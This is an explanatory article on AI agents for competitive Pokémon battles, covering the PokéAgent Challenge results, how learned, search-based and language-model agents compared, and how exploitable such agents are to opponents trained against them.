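Before Metamon and Foul Play met in a tournament, Grigsby and colleagues compared them over 300 battles per generation. Metamon was ahead in the first two generations and level with Foul Play in the third and fourth. The group then joined the developers of PokéChamp to organise the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025.

The battling competition ran from July to November on a separate server for programs. It had two formats, one from the first generation and one from the ninth, the latest on the site at the time. Entrants played about 75,000 practice battles and 35,000 more in a two-week qualifying round. Eight teams in each format advanced to a knockout tournament, where the first team to win 50 games won each match.

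Luck mattered much less in these long matches. An agent with a 45 percent chance of winning each game would win a best-of-three match about 43 percent of the time, but would be the first to reach 50 wins only about 16 percent of the time.

| Format | Winner | Method | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | PA-Agent | Learned from recorded battles, building on Metamon | 50–28 against 4thLesson |
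| Ninth generation | Foul Play | Search | 50–14 against Q |

PA-Agent's developers trained it in six rounds. They began with only human battles and gradually replaced them with games between their own models, until human battles made up 10 percent of the data. They also tested possible teams against more than 50 others and kept those that won over 60 percent of the time. Part of the agent's success may therefore have come from its teams rather than its choices during battle.

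Foul Play easily won the final in the modern format but finished eighth in the first-generation qualifying round. Modern battles show the opponent's six species at the start, which makes it easier to estimate the team's hidden details. They are also shorter, so a ten-turn search covers more of the game. Either factor could explain the difference in results, as could the amount of data available to Foul Play's rivals.

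Karten and colleagues report that teams building on the organisers' learned agents took 13 of the 16 places in the knockout tournaments. Foul Play took two of the others, and Porygon2AI, which was trained in a league inspired by AlphaStar's, took the last. Most of the finalists therefore had related networks or training data, and may have shared weaknesses that they could not expose in each other. Foul Play's win shows that an agent built differently could beat them, but not whether it exploited a shared weakness.

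The organisers released some of their agents and kept others private until the end. Many entrants finished just above the best released agent, and only a smaller group could compete with the private ones. Entrants could train against a released agent and learn to beat it in particular, so results against the private agents were a better test of general strength. The organisers' best agent led the first-generation qualifying round but wasn't eligible for prizes.

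A match of up to 99 games would also have suited an agent that learned its opponent's habits from one game to the next. There is no mention of such learning in the winners' descriptions. Metamon, on which PA-Agent was based, starts each battle with no record of earlier ones. Grigsby and colleagues suggest including earlier battles against the same player, which would be a natural way to test whether memory helps in a match this long.

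### Where the language models finished

All the top entrants in the battling competition used reinforcement learning or search, and none relied on a language model to choose its moves. Karten and colleagues conclude that language models do not yet estimate probabilities or model opponents reliably from a prompt alone.

The competition is weak evidence about opponent modelling in particular. Language models respond slowly, so they often ran out of time or fell back on a simpler method under the competition's time limits. The organisers have since added a separate leaderboard with almost unlimited time. The learned agents, unlike the language models, had also trained on millions of Pokémon battles, so they could have won through better knowledge of the game.

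After a small tactical mistake, the weaker language models sometimes made more mistakes and lost battles they could still have won. Karten and colleagues call this "panic behavior". Hu and colleagues used a similar name for PokéLLMon's repeated switching, but Karten and colleagues' term covers any chain of errors after a setback.

If setbacks do cause further errors, a successful trick harms the agent beyond the turn it wastes. But a bad position is also harder to play, and an observer may notice more errors in a battle that ends in defeat. A researcher could compare equally bad positions, some that followed a mistake by the agent and others where it chose well but had bad luck, such as an attack that missed. More errors after its own mistakes would suggest that the record of those mistakes was affecting its choices.

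Models released since the paper appeared in March 2026 may do better, but their scores on other tests are an uncertain guide to how well they battle. Karten and colleagues compared the battle results of 16 language models with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The benchmark most closely related to battling had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the results, and the average strength of the correlations was 0.45. Several models that led on standard tests did badly in battles.

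### Training an opponent to beat one agent

The competition's agents had to beat many different opponents. In VGC-Bench, Angliss and colleagues instead measured how often an opponent could win if it trained against one particular agent.

VGC-Bench uses the official two-against-two format, and its strongest agent always practised with the same team. That agent beat an intermediate player in all five games and an advanced player in two of five. It also won games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships, although Angliss and colleagues don't say how many.

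That agent was one of the four that a trained opponent learned to beat almost every time. The other three had trained with 3, 10 and 30 teams. Training with more teams made an agent better at handling teams it had never seen. The 30-team agent won 67 of 100 games against the one-team agent when both used unfamiliar teams. But training with more teams did not noticeably protect an agent against an opponent trained to beat it.

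The near-perfect score measures each agent's worst case. Angliss and colleagues define exploitability as the opponent's highest win rate over the possible pairings of teams, so an agent that is hard to exploit with most teams could still have a high score. The opponent also started as a copy of an agent trained to imitate human games, so it didn't have to learn the game from scratch.

The results don't show how the trained opponents won. They may have predicted the agents' replies, as the human with Kyurem may have done, or led the agents into positions the agents misjudged, as the adversaries did with KataGo. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the agent's probabilities the same and giving the opponent a less accurate forecast of the agent's next action. If the opponent still won nearly every game, it probably wasn't relying on predicting the agent's replies.

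### What Yu's informed opponent could not find

The opponents that Angliss and colleagues trained won nearly every game, while the informed opponent in Yu's test won only 49.6 percent of games against PokaiTrainer when PokaiTrainer drew its actions from the equilibrium mix. The two tests were designed to find different weaknesses, so PokaiTrainer isn't necessarily that much harder to exploit.

Yu's informed opponent chose its replies using the agent's estimates of what each combination of actions was worth, so it could punish an agent for choosing actions in the wrong proportions but couldn't detect errors in the estimates themselves. Yu found that PokaiTrainer's network is consistently too optimistic early in a game, and an opponent trained through trial and error might learn to exploit that.

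The informed opponent could also choose only from actions that the agent had considered. PokaiTrainer examines a shortlist of 16 combined actions for the opponent's two Pokémon. On the ladder, the shortlist included the opponent's actual combination on 64 percent of the turns that Yu could check. It included each Pokémon's individual action 97 percent of the time, so the agent mostly missed particular combinations.

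An early version had a more serious gap because its lists left out Protect, a move that blocks attacks for one turn, on 48 percent of the turns when the opponent could have used it. Protect can waste an attack much as a trick switch does. An opponent restricted to the same lists would never have found this weakness on those turns, but a person could have. Yu fixed the problem by changing how the program ranked the opponent's actions, which raised the program's win rate in one test from 42 to 58 percent.

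The same caution applies to the informed opponent's 83.6 percent win rate against decoupled UCT. Yu took this selection rule from Foul Play but ran it inside PokaiTrainer, with a different network and format. The test shows that the rule can produce exploitable choices, but Yu didn't test Foul Play itself. The result also depends on how long a program searches, since ten times as many search steps roughly halved the rule's weakness in Yu's positions.

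### Why a high rating can hide a weakness

A rating summarises how an agent does against the opponents it happens to meet. Suppose an agent wins 75 percent of its games against ordinary players but only 5 percent against anyone who knows a certain trick. If 2 percent of its opponents know the trick, it wins 73.6 percent overall. Over 400 games, chance could move the result by about four points either way, so the developer would probably not notice the 1.4-point drop. If players shared the trick and half of the agent's opponents used it, the agent would win only 40 percent.

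A single rating also can't describe agents that beat each other in a circle. The organisers of the PokéAgent Challenge ranked agents mainly with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent i a strength r_i and estimates its chance of beating agent j as:

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

Angliss and colleagues found three agents that beat one another in a circle. The first beat the second in 83 of 100 games, and the second beat the third in 83 of 100. Under the rating model, the first should then beat the third about 96 percent of the time, but the first agent won only 38 of 100 games. Someone choosing an opponent to beat the first agent would need to know that result, which the ratings would not show.

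Ladder opponents rarely have much opportunity to find a weakness, because most play the agent only once or a few times, and Yu's opponents weren't told they were playing a program. PokaiTrainer won 89 of 150 best-of-three matches in its two main runs, and its rating usually stayed between 1350 and 1400. In a later run, it won 52 of its first 81 matches but only 28 of the next 61. Yu looked for a cause and found no explanation except chance. If a few opponents had learned to exploit the agent during a run like that, the rating would not have shown it.

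More search didn't visibly help on the ladder either. A version that typically looked three turns ahead instead of two, and calculated more at each step, beat the standard version in about 60 percent of their games. Against people, it won 56 percent of its games and the standard version won 53 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SynRL-V1+SP had already shown that better results against a copy of an agent don't necessarily carry over to people.

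Yu came closer to testing informed human opponents in a series of private matches. Thirteen people chose to play PokaiTrainer, knowing it was a program. After each game, they received its probabilities for every decision it had calculated and its forecast of their actions. The agent won 98 of 154 games.

Two people played most of the matches. Against one, the agent won 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the next 36, which could mean the player was learning. Against the other, it won 10 of the first 17 and 12 of the next 17. Yu concludes that the results neither show that people adapted nor rule it out. The players were volunteers with unknown ratings, and nobody had asked them to look for the agent's weaknesses.

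One of the teams Yu tested relied on surprise. A person had recently won a major tournament with it, but when PokaiTrainer played both sides, it finished last of 32 and won about 25 percent of its games. Yu attributes this to the team profiting from human expectations, and says the agent neither used the surprise nor fell for it. The agent may have played the team badly, in which case its opponent never faced the trick that had worked on people.
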